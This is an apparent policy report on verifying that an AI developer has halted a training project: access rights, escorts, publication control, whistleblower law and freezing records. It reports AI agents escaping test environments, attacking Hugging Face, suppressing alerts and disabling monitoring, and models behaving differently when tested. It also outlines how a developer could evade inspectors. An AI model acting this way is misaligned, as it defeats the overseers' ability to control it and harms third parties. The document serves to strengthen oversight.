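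AI regulators could copy banking's rules on regulatory staff's pay and later jobs. Congress exempted the federal bank regulators from the ordinary civil service pay scale so they could compete for staff. A senior examiner who was responsible for a bank may not work for it for a year after leaving the government.

Neither system has prevented capture, in which overseers come to share the views of the company they oversee. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision at its request and found that its examiners were too deferential to the banks. One person he interviewed said they had seen capture happen within three weeks.

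The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is a more worrying example because it involved a stop order. In late 2001 the commission's staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year so that its owner could look for cracks, but then let it run until mid-February. Soon after the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel, even though resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout. The commission's inspector general concluded that the staff had agreed to the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

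### Who should do what

A regulator's own staff or a court-appointed monitor should confirm that a project has stopped, because the overseer has to be able to enter against the developer's wishes. Either could borrow engineers from AISI or CAISI. Consultancies that do no other business with the developer could help with large, routine tasks, such as matching 100,000 chips to a list of serial numbers. Officials could then check a sample of the results.

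An investigation into why a model misbehaved needs the skills of a group like METR or Apollo, preferably with a legal right of access so that the group doesn't depend on the developer inviting it back. Licensed verifiers would suit regular audits, where there is time to assign them at random. Public institutes could test the model again before a restart, but a regulator or court should decide whether to allow it. The officials who decide should not be those who have spent two years in the developer's offices.

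No US official has a general power to send inspectors into a laboratory to check a pause, so a developer that wants outsiders to believe in its pause has to invite an overseer itself. It could make the oversight more credible by asking CAISI or a court-approved arbitrator to choose the overseer, paying the whole fee in advance to a third party, and giving up the right to end the contract before the overseer has reported.

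## Getting access, by contract and by compulsion

Independent oversight achieves little if the developer decides what the overseer may see. Outsiders have gained access to frontier laboratories in two ways. Developers have granted it by contract, which has given evaluators their closest view of unreleased models but lets the developer refuse. Officials have also demanded access under a statute or through a court. A developer can't lawfully refuse such a demand, but it can answer slowly and narrowly.

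### What an overseer needs to see

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary laboratory, has received the order to end its R7 run. Each kind of access would help the overseer answer a different question.

| Access | Question it helps to answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model queries | Can anyone still use R7, and is it still dangerous? | Shows only that one route is closed |
| Weights and checkpoints | Has anyone trained R7 further since the deadline? | Covers only the copies Larkfield hands over |
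| Training data and code | What did the run reward, and could another run repeat it? | Takes experts weeks to read |
| Job scheduler and logs | What ran, on which chips, and until when? | Larkfield keeps the records |
| Monitoring alerts | What did R7's agents do, and who noticed? | Misses whatever the monitors missed |
| Internal messages | What did staff know, and did they discuss moving the run? | Huge volume, much of it private |
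| Staff | What do the records leave out? | Staff may fear for their jobs |
| Premises | Are the declared chips there, and are they idle? | Reveals nothing about other sites |

The job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips, is the best place to start. By reading its records and visiting the building, an overseer could compare what Larkfield's software reports with what the machines are doing.

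Evaluators have traditionally had the first kind of access and little else. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints before release, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

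An overseer who finds no alerts in the monitoring records needs to know whether the monitors were working. Boone reports that California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's disclosure in October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Outside investigators also need enough time to use their access. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

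### How much to take on trust

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which run from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking meant to withstand deception.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of one system. AAL-1 is the best that current practice offers, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. An AAL-1 audit might find that a safeguard on R7 was faulty, but it couldn't rule out a second copy of R7 running elsewhere. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole organisation. That could rule out many honest mistakes, such as an automated process that still calls a model everyone believes is switched off.

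An AAL-3 auditor would make fewer assumptions and examine more of the company's systems and processes. This would leave much less room for undeclared work, though a determined developer might still hide some. Only AAL-4 would rule out serious deception. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either level.

An unqualified claim that "we have stopped" requires AAL-4, because the developer may be lying. Nobody can fully confirm such a claim today. But Larkfield could claim only that R7 ended by 14:00 and that no job on the declared chips has loaded an R7 checkpoint since. An overseer could test much of that narrower claim without a complete audit of the company, using power readings, cloud providers' records and other evidence that Larkfield doesn't control.

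AAL-2 access would still be useful, because developers can also accidentally fail to stop. The run that led to OpenAI's September pause continued after it should have ended automatically, and an outsider with a view of the scheduler could have seen that.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. A finding that a project has stopped could be wrong within the hour, because an engineer only has to reload a checkpoint to restart the work. The overseer therefore needs access for as long as the stop lasts.

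### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in independent evaluators with access like that of employees, and Sam Altman made a matching promise for OpenAI the same day.

"Employee-like" is a loose standard, because employees in the same laboratory have very different access. An engineer on a training team can start jobs and open checkpoints, but a salesperson can't. METR proposed a better test in October, in a passage that Mother Jones quotes. Outsiders running experiments would ideally see as much of the code and infrastructure as staff who work on similar problems, including the training code and the software that simulates a model's working environment. By that test, someone checking a stop should see what the engineers who run the cluster see.

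Anthropic seems to have come closer to keeping its promise, at least with the six METR researchers it admitted in October. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's model development. The assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

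### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. thezvi quotes the main terms. Apollo Research gave its own account in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce gave its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Question | Length | Access | Exclusions |
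|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Four months, six people | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest RL run produce misbehaviour that its tests missed? | No length given | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run | Other runs; the broader survey METR had proposed |
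| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests after training? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety case documents | Anything further that OpenAI declines to show |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models as they train? | No length given | "Deep access" to models and systems, not itemised | None announced |

Some of this access is substantial. Transluce will be able to run some of its own tests and read raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers) from models including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo will see the results of RL runs, with the scores the model received and any reasoning OpenAI recorded, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

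Goodfire, by contrast, specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. A regulator shouldn't count it as oversight, though it may well make the models safer.

OpenAI keeps control over access at several points. It can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, though it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. That promise is valuable but hard to enforce, because after a serious incident a company could describe almost any record as a security risk. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

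Transluce can appeal a refusal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of the foundation that oversees the company. The appeals process Transluce describes does not include an arbitrator or a regulator.

Access to staff may be the biggest gap. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. The terms that thezvi quotes are consistent with this, since they mention conversations with researchers only for Apollo and Transluce. Apollo can suggest names for OpenAI's list of approved employees. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee who wanted to report that a paused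 run was still going would probably not use that route.

### A first phase, or a retreat

Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed go further and call the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled in a statement quoted by thezvi that outside auditors had been negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why they were negotiating after what Altman had said, nobody had a good answer. The three have reason to criticise their former employer, but the published terms support their view of the programme.

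OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. The company also says assessors may ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

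A pilot is a reasonable way to start, since neither side has much experience and a careless arrangement could leak model weights. But Altman didn't present his promise as a distant goal. thezvi also points out that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention the September pledge.

For a stopped project, the narrow scope would be a worse problem than the short duration. METR can study OpenAI's largest RL run because both sides agreed on that run beforehand. An overseer checking a pause has to look for undisclosed runs, but the resources OpenAI lists for its assessors don't include the job scheduler or a chip inventory.

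### What the European Commission can demand

Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act give the European Commission access rights that don't depend on a contract. Article 91 lets it demand the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, plus any further information it needs to judge whether they comply with the Act. The documentation normally covers the training process, the data and the amount of compute used. An official could use it to check whether a later run was larger than the developer claimed.

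When it requests information, the Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. A developer that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can face the same maximum fine as one that defies a recall. The Commission sent its first binding requests in August 2026.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if documents aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can demand access through an API, the interface that lets other software query a model, or by further technical means, including the source code. Unlike OpenAI's four assessors, these experts would be backed by the threat of a fine if the developer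 shut them out.

These powers would still not be enough for an overseer to check a stop. Neither article lets officials enter a data centre, question staff or search internal messages. By contrast, a 2003 regulation allows the Commission's competition inspectors to enter a company's premises, copy its records, seal rooms and ask employees to explain documents. It is also doubtful that the Commission could demand information about a new model still in training, because the AI Act exempts research done before a model reaches the market.

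### Subpoenas

In the United States, the usual tool is the subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. California's attorney general can issue one during an investigation, before suing anyone and without asking a judge. If the company refuses, he has to ask a court to order compliance, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it defies that order. The company can meanwhile argue that the demand is too broad.

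Rob Bonta used this power against OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. He served the subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, and announced it on 1 October, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. By then, OpenAI was already restarting the training it had paused.

Other states have asked for information too. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI about the breach, according to its attorney general's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A joint demand adds political pressure, but a state still needs a subpoena or a lawsuit to force an answer.

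### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has tested the allegations.

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. According to the complaint, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites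 in June, and that agents gained administrator-level control of critical systems inside OpenAI. CBS News also reports the allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the agents' escape before the attack, despite assuring the public that it strictly controlled its tests.

The second claim is public nuisance, which under California law means a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. California judges have sometimes accepted broad nuisance claims. In 2017 an appeals court upheld the liability of three companies that had promoted lead paint decades earlier, but in 2021 a judge rejected a nuisance case against opioid manufacturers. Bonta's claim is unusual because much of the harm he describes is a risk of future attacks, and OpenAI will probably argue that a risk doesn't count as a nuisance.

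Bonta wants injunctions, the return of money gained through unfair competition, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties. The injunctions would make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If he wins, someone will have to check that OpenAI complies, and the judge could appoint a monitor to do it.

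The penalties could be tiny or very large, depending on how the judge counts violations. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the judge counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI could easily afford. Misleading statements can produce far more violations. In 2022 a California appeals court left Johnson & Johnson with about $302 million in penalties for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted misleading communications one by one.

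Bonta's office says that incidents like the Hugging Face attack "may just be the tip of the iceberg", and that the full scope is unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered its "detailed questions", the Los Angeles Times reports. But the state's most striking figure, the 80 incidents, came from OpenAI, so the company has evidently told the state something. Outsiders can't judge how much it has held back without seeing the questions and the replies. Bonta has also asked anyone with relevant information to contact his office, which would help him check OpenAI's answers.

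OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the company has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned behaviour since the breach. In his statement to Boone, he cited its technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He said OpenAI had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. After the subpoena, the company had also promised to provide information about the incident and its response.

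No ruling on the claims is known. The suit gives Bonta new ways to obtain evidence, because each side in a California lawsuit can question witnesses under oath, demand documents and ask to inspect the other's property. An inspection could eventually get his experts into a data centre. But a plaintiff normally must wait ten days after serving the lawsuit before demanding one, and the defendant then has 30 days to respond. Unless a judge shortened these periods, OpenAI's 11-day September pause would have been over before the first response was due.

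### Terms to settle before an emergency

Developers and overseers can agree on most access terms while nothing is wrong, and a legislature or court could impose similar terms on a developer that won't agree. The deadlines below would suit a large laboratory such as Larkfield. The terms also need to specify in advance what the overseer may publish.

1. Access begins automatically when an authority issues a stop order or the developer announces a pause. The overseer gets into the systems within two hours and into the main data centre within six.
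2. The developer vets a named team and several substitutes beforehand, so that it can't use background checks to delay entry.
3. The team has working, read-only accounts for the job scheduler, storage logs, access logs and monitoring system. Both sides test the accounts every three months.
4. The terms cover every machine the developer owns or rents. The developer authorises its cloud providers in writing to answer the overseer directly.
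5. The overseer can examine internal-only models and intermediate checkpoints, with enough compute to run its own tests under the limits of the stop.
6. Automatic deletion of logs, messages and checkpoints ends as soon as a stop begins, and no employee can override this alone.
7. The overseer chooses whom to interview. Employees may approach it without telling the company, and the company may not punish them for doing so.
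8. The two sides agree on how to search internal messages, including who removes private conversations and legal advice.
9. The developer can refuse a request only on listed grounds and in writing. An outside arbitrator rules within 24 hours, and the developer preserves the disputed material in the meantime.
10. Access lasts until the stop has formally ended. The developer can't terminate the agreement before then, even if its ordinary contract with the overseer expires.
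11. The two sides rehearse once a year, with a real but harmless training run that the overseer has to find and confirm as stopped.

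## Escorts, trade secrets and the right to publish

An overseer with good access sees the information a developer's rivals would most like to have. Larkfield's job records show how much compute R7 needed, and its training code shows what the laboratory rewarded. Larkfield has commercial reasons to keep both secret, but secrecy can also protect the public. If an evaluator took the R7 weights, or a spy stole them from an evaluator's laptop, a model too dangerous for Larkfield to run could soon be running where no court could stop it.

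Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some of the international agreements they study. It also arises within a single company. A person familiar with laboratories' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a laboratory regards as crucial intellectual property.

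Weights and methods need different protection. Weights are huge files, so a developer can protect them by keeping them on machines without removable drives and monitoring the network. A training method may fit in a sentence, and an evaluator who has understood it will still know it after leaving. Developers therefore have to rely on confidentiality terms and limits on where an evaluator works next to protect methods. OpenAI has included conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessors.

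### What escorts did under the INF Treaty

Arms inspectors have long handled this conflict by accepting escorts. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a class of ground-launched missiles. It took effect in June 1988, and its inspections ended on 31 May 2001, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts online, gave escorts many duties, including examining the inspectors' equipment at the airport and impounding anything the inspection didn't require. For a short-notice inspection, the team leader then named the site, and the hosts had nine hours to get the team there.

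Inspectors could not take photographs themselves. An escort took any they wanted with the inspectors' own instant camera, which made two prints so that each side could keep one. An inspector and an escort both signed every recorded measurement. Inspectors asked questions through the escort, who had to clear up any ambiguity. If the escort did not, the report included the question and any photographs.

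The escorts had broad control over where the inspectors travelled, but much less over what they examined. Once on site, the team could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a missile or launcher covered by the treaty. It could post people at the exits and search large vehicles before they left. In some inspections the hosts could keep a large object covered, but they had to show that it wasn't one of those missiles, for example by partly uncovering it or weighing it.

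The hosts could add written comments to the report but could not block its release. Inspectors needed permission from their own government to disclose what they had learned, not from the government they had inspected.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention may take inspectors into a factory or military base that holds secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* therefore combines a timetable with a procedure called managed access. Most deadlines run from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport.

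| Time limit | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The inspected state learns which site the team will visit |
| 12 hours after arrival | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes a wider one |
| 36 hours | The state has brought the team to the perimeter |
| 72 hours after reaching the site | If the two sides still disagree, the state's perimeter stands |
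| 108 hours after arrival | The team gets access inside the perimeter originally requested |
| 84 hours of inspection | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |

Inside the perimeter, the state and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see. The state may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking for certain listed substances. It may also ask the inspectors to enter only a set number of buildings, which they choose, or in exceptional cases admit only individual inspectors to a sensitive area.

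In return, if the state withholds full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way, such as letting them look into a room from the doorway. It may not use its right to protect secrets to conceal a violation. The inspectors' report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, and whether that was enough for them to do their job. The state can ask the inspectorate to keep unrelated confidential information out of the final report, but the inspectorate decides.

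India's National Authority CWC tells its escort officers to protect a facility's confidential information and to clear up any doubts that arise during the inspection. An escort who only protects information isn't providing managed access.

Since no state has ever requested such an inspection, nobody has tried these rules against a government with something to hide.

### Managed access in a laboratory

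AI overseers shouldn't copy the convention's timetable. With 12 hours' notice and up to 108 hours before access, an inspected state can have five days to clean up. Deleted logs may leave no trace, unlike chemicals, which may still be detectable in the soil. The exit rules are also inadequate, because they let inspectors watch vehicles but not search people. Someone could carry a model checkpoint out in a pocket or send it over the network, so from the moment an order takes effect, someone other than Larkfield should be recording its outgoing network traffic.

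Logging off computers during an inspection is a sensible precaution in a chemical plant, but in an AI laboratory it would hide most of what the overseer came to see. The laboratory needs other ways to answer questions without revealing its secrets.

| What Larkfield wants to hide | What the overseer needs to know | Another way to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The weights in an unlisted file | Is it an R7 checkpoint or a descendant of one? | An isolated machine compares the file with R7 and reports only how similar they are |
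| A new run's training code | Does the run reuse R7's tasks or scoring? | One vetted inspector reads the code on site and takes nothing away |
| A customer's data on rented chips | Is R7 running there? | The overseer lists the model files in use but doesn't see the customer's inputs |
| Messages about future products | Did staff discuss moving R7? | An outside lawyer runs the overseer's search and removes unrelated passages |

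This works only if the overseer's question is specific. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around particular safety claims a developer makes, which evaluators try to verify or falsify. Larkfield could answer "Is this file an R7 checkpoint?" in several ways, but an overseer who asked whether the company was being careful would need to read almost everything.

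Random selection can also limit what an overseer sees. Suppose Larkfield lets the overseer open only 300 of its 12,500 servers, and the overseer picks them at random. If 125 servers, or 1 per cent, are secretly running R7, the chance that all 300 are clean is about 0.99^300, or 5 per cent, so the overseer has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that is running it. This calculation no longer holds if the escort picks the servers or has an hour's warning to move the job.

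Overseers also have secrets to protect, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its model to pass the test. MINT Research describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark that used secure computation, a way of calculating on data that stays hidden, and says the computation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers as saying of another test that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

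### When an escort steers the inspection

In October 2026, Reuters reported discussions about having laboratory employees observe embedded teams at work, alongside the proposed bar on working at two laboratories at once. An observer could find a missing file, explain an internal abbreviation or stop an evaluator from pasting training code into an outside chatbot. But the observer would also learn which records interested the evaluators, perhaps early enough for a manager to prepare an explanation, and other employees would be less candid in front of the observer.

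Escorts can protect secrets by limiting how inspectors handle what they find, but they can also steer an inspection by influencing what inspectors look at, when they see it, or what staff tell them. The INF protocol mostly prevented steering by giving inspectors free access to the site. Inspectors had to direct their questions through the escort, but that mattered less for missiles, which they could measure, than it would for a training run whose designers may be the only people who know its purpose.

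In November 2002 the Security Council gave UN weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to interview people in private. Their head, Hans Blix, told the council in January 2003 that his team had asked to interview about 11 people in Baghdad, but that all of them would speak only with an Iraqi official present or at the offices of Iraq's monitoring directorate. Investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so the officials' presence may have deprived Iraq of some credible witnesses in its favour.

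Six rules would help keep Larkfield's escorts to their proper job.

1. The overseer chooses the rooms, servers and records, and names each one only when it is ready to look. The escort then has 15 minutes to provide access.
2. Escorts may stop an inspector from copying, photographing or removing something. If they stop an inspector from looking at it, that counts as a refusal, and Larkfield must offer another way of answering the question.
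3. Both sides sign a log of refusals. It records the time, the item, the reason, the alternative offered and whether that alternative settled the question. The overseer publishes the log with its report, in general terms where necessary.
4. Escorts, managers and company lawyers stay out of interviews. Employees may bring a lawyer or colleague of their own choosing.
5. The overseer interviews some staff at random as well as those it particularly wants to see, so that an informant doesn't stand out.
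6. Escorts come from outside the flagged project and don't tell its managers what the overseer has looked at.

The log is useful even if every refusal seems reasonable by itself. If Larkfield refuses 40 requests and all of them are about one server hall, the overseer knows to press harder about that hall.

### Who controls the report

In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Yet two unnamed sources told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. By 8 October, according to one source, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

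Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learn how its models operate. A right of approval is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement, and it would apply to the evaluators whose independence is least proven. Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, may be one of these new firms. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

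Contracts may be stricter than these public positions. Reuters saw one that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the laboratory's consent. Technology companies commonly use such clauses, but their effect depends heavily on how they define confidential information. If the definition covers everything an evaluator learns on site, the evaluator controls little more than the wording of what the laboratory lets it publish.

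OpenAI's November agreements are more generous than that. Transluce has editorial control of its report, though OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact even the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

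A good explanation has to be specific. Suppose Larkfield asks the overseer to leave out the name of a training method. The overseer can report that R7 ended at 13:52 and that the omission does not affect that finding. If Larkfield has withheld the logs of 400 servers, the overseer should report that it cannot tell whether R7 ran on them, and no developer should be able to remove such a statement.

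Developers can also influence a report without redacting anything. METR and Redwood Research said they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They also said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. Unlike a redaction, a change of emphasis is invisible to readers. It would be better to follow the INF protocol and print the developer's written comments with the report, so that the overseer changes the report only to correct factual errors.

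An overseer should delay publishing some details. A full account of how R7's agents switched off an alarm might help someone else's agents do the same, so the overseer could withhold the technique for 90 days while developers fixed the weakness. But the overseer should announce immediately whether Larkfield has stopped. Under Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models, an overseer could tell the public nothing about R7, because Larkfield never released it.

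### Attesting to what employees said

Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

This rule has some justification, because an engineer may be mistaken about a run that someone else managed, and an assessor that published the mistake would find it hard to correct. But if an employee told Apollo that a paused run was still going, OpenAI would be less willing to confirm that than anything else. Asking OpenAI to attest to the claim would also warn the company and might reveal who had talked.

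An overseer checking a stop should look at the job scheduler before asking the company for attestation. It should send several statements together, without names, and treat a week's silence as a refusal. If an employee describes a continuing danger, the overseer should be free to immediately tell the authority that issued the order, whether or not the company attests to anything.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

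OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, while The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) says all three had. Korbak described himself as OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

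Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really dismissed for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The three said in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

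Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports OpenAI's reply that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. The company said it forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It didn't describe the breach, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

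The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have proof but be unable to publish it without exposing more confidential material, and the researchers have an interest in how people see their departure. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. So far it hasn't pulled back entirely, since METR is one of the four assessors it engaged in November.

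The dispute affects other staff whoever is right. Employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information and contact with outsiders, but not exactly what the three supposedly did wrong. Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Staff already had some reason for caution. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that the investigation before Altman's return to OpenAI's board in 2024 gave employees no confidential way to share information with the investigators.

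A developer can reduce this fear by giving staff a written list of what they may tell the overseer, and by agreeing that nothing they tell the overseer in a secure room counts as a leak. The overseer already has a duty of confidentiality, so rivals would learn nothing. The developer could also be required to give an outside arbitrator its reasons before dismissing anyone who worked on the flagged project. The arbitrator could privately ask the overseer whether that person was a source and keep the answer from the developer.

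### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 protects some of these employees. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. They need only reasonable cause to believe this. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

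The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher probably qualifies, but a data-centre technician who notices a forbidden run may not. The technician could rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects almost any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or a superior. That would help if Larkfield was defying a court order, but it might not if the company was only breaking a voluntary pause, which isn't in itself illegal.

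Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people are immune from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who sent R7's job records to the attorney general for that purpose would probably be safe from a trade-secrets claim, but one who sent them to METR probably wouldn't be.

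The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report a breach to their employer or a public authority. It also protects public disclosure in limited cases, such as an imminent danger to the public.

None of these laws clearly protects an employee for talking to a private evaluator. Korbak might have a claim under SB 53 over his internal warnings if they concerned a danger serious enough for the act to cover, but a claim over his conversations with METR would be harder to make. A court that orders a stop could narrow this gap by appointing the overseer as an officer of the court and forbidding the developer to retaliate against anyone who speaks to it. For voluntary pauses, the developer could accept the same ban in a contract that employees themselves can enforce. California's legislature could go further by adding independent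 assessors to the people SB 53 lets employees report to.

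## Checking that the project has stopped

The Larkfield order takes effect at noon on 1 March, and R7 has to end by 14:00. The overseer's team is already on site with working accounts. It first has to verify that R7 ended on time, which usually takes hours. Then, for as long as the stop lasts, it has to verify that nobody has continued R7 at the declared site or anywhere else.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sorts the available methods into six layers: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between them, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could expose a large violation on its own. Overseers could start using the last three, which depend on people, at short notice. The first three are technical, and a determined developer could probably get round them until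 engineers develop them much further. The team should therefore treat a single technical reading as a reason to ask questions, and check whether records controlled by different people agree.

### Freezing the records

The team copies the records before anyone can alter or delete them, starting with those that vanish soonest. The list of programs running on a server is lost when the server restarts, so the team takes one from the machines themselves at noon and another at 14:00. Comparing the two will reveal any program that R7's agents started and that kept running after R7 ended, even if the job scheduler doesn't list it. The team then copies the scheduler's records, the storage and access logs, the monitoring alerts and the network records, all going back at least to the start of R7.

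The overseer keeps the copies on its own machines and gives a hash of each file to the authority that issued the order, so that any later change will show. From then on, Larkfield's systems should send every new log entry to the overseer as they write it. Scher suggests keeping a cryptographically signed ledger of a developer's code for later audit, and a similar ledger would work for logs. If each entry contains the hash of the one before, removing an entry breaks the chain.

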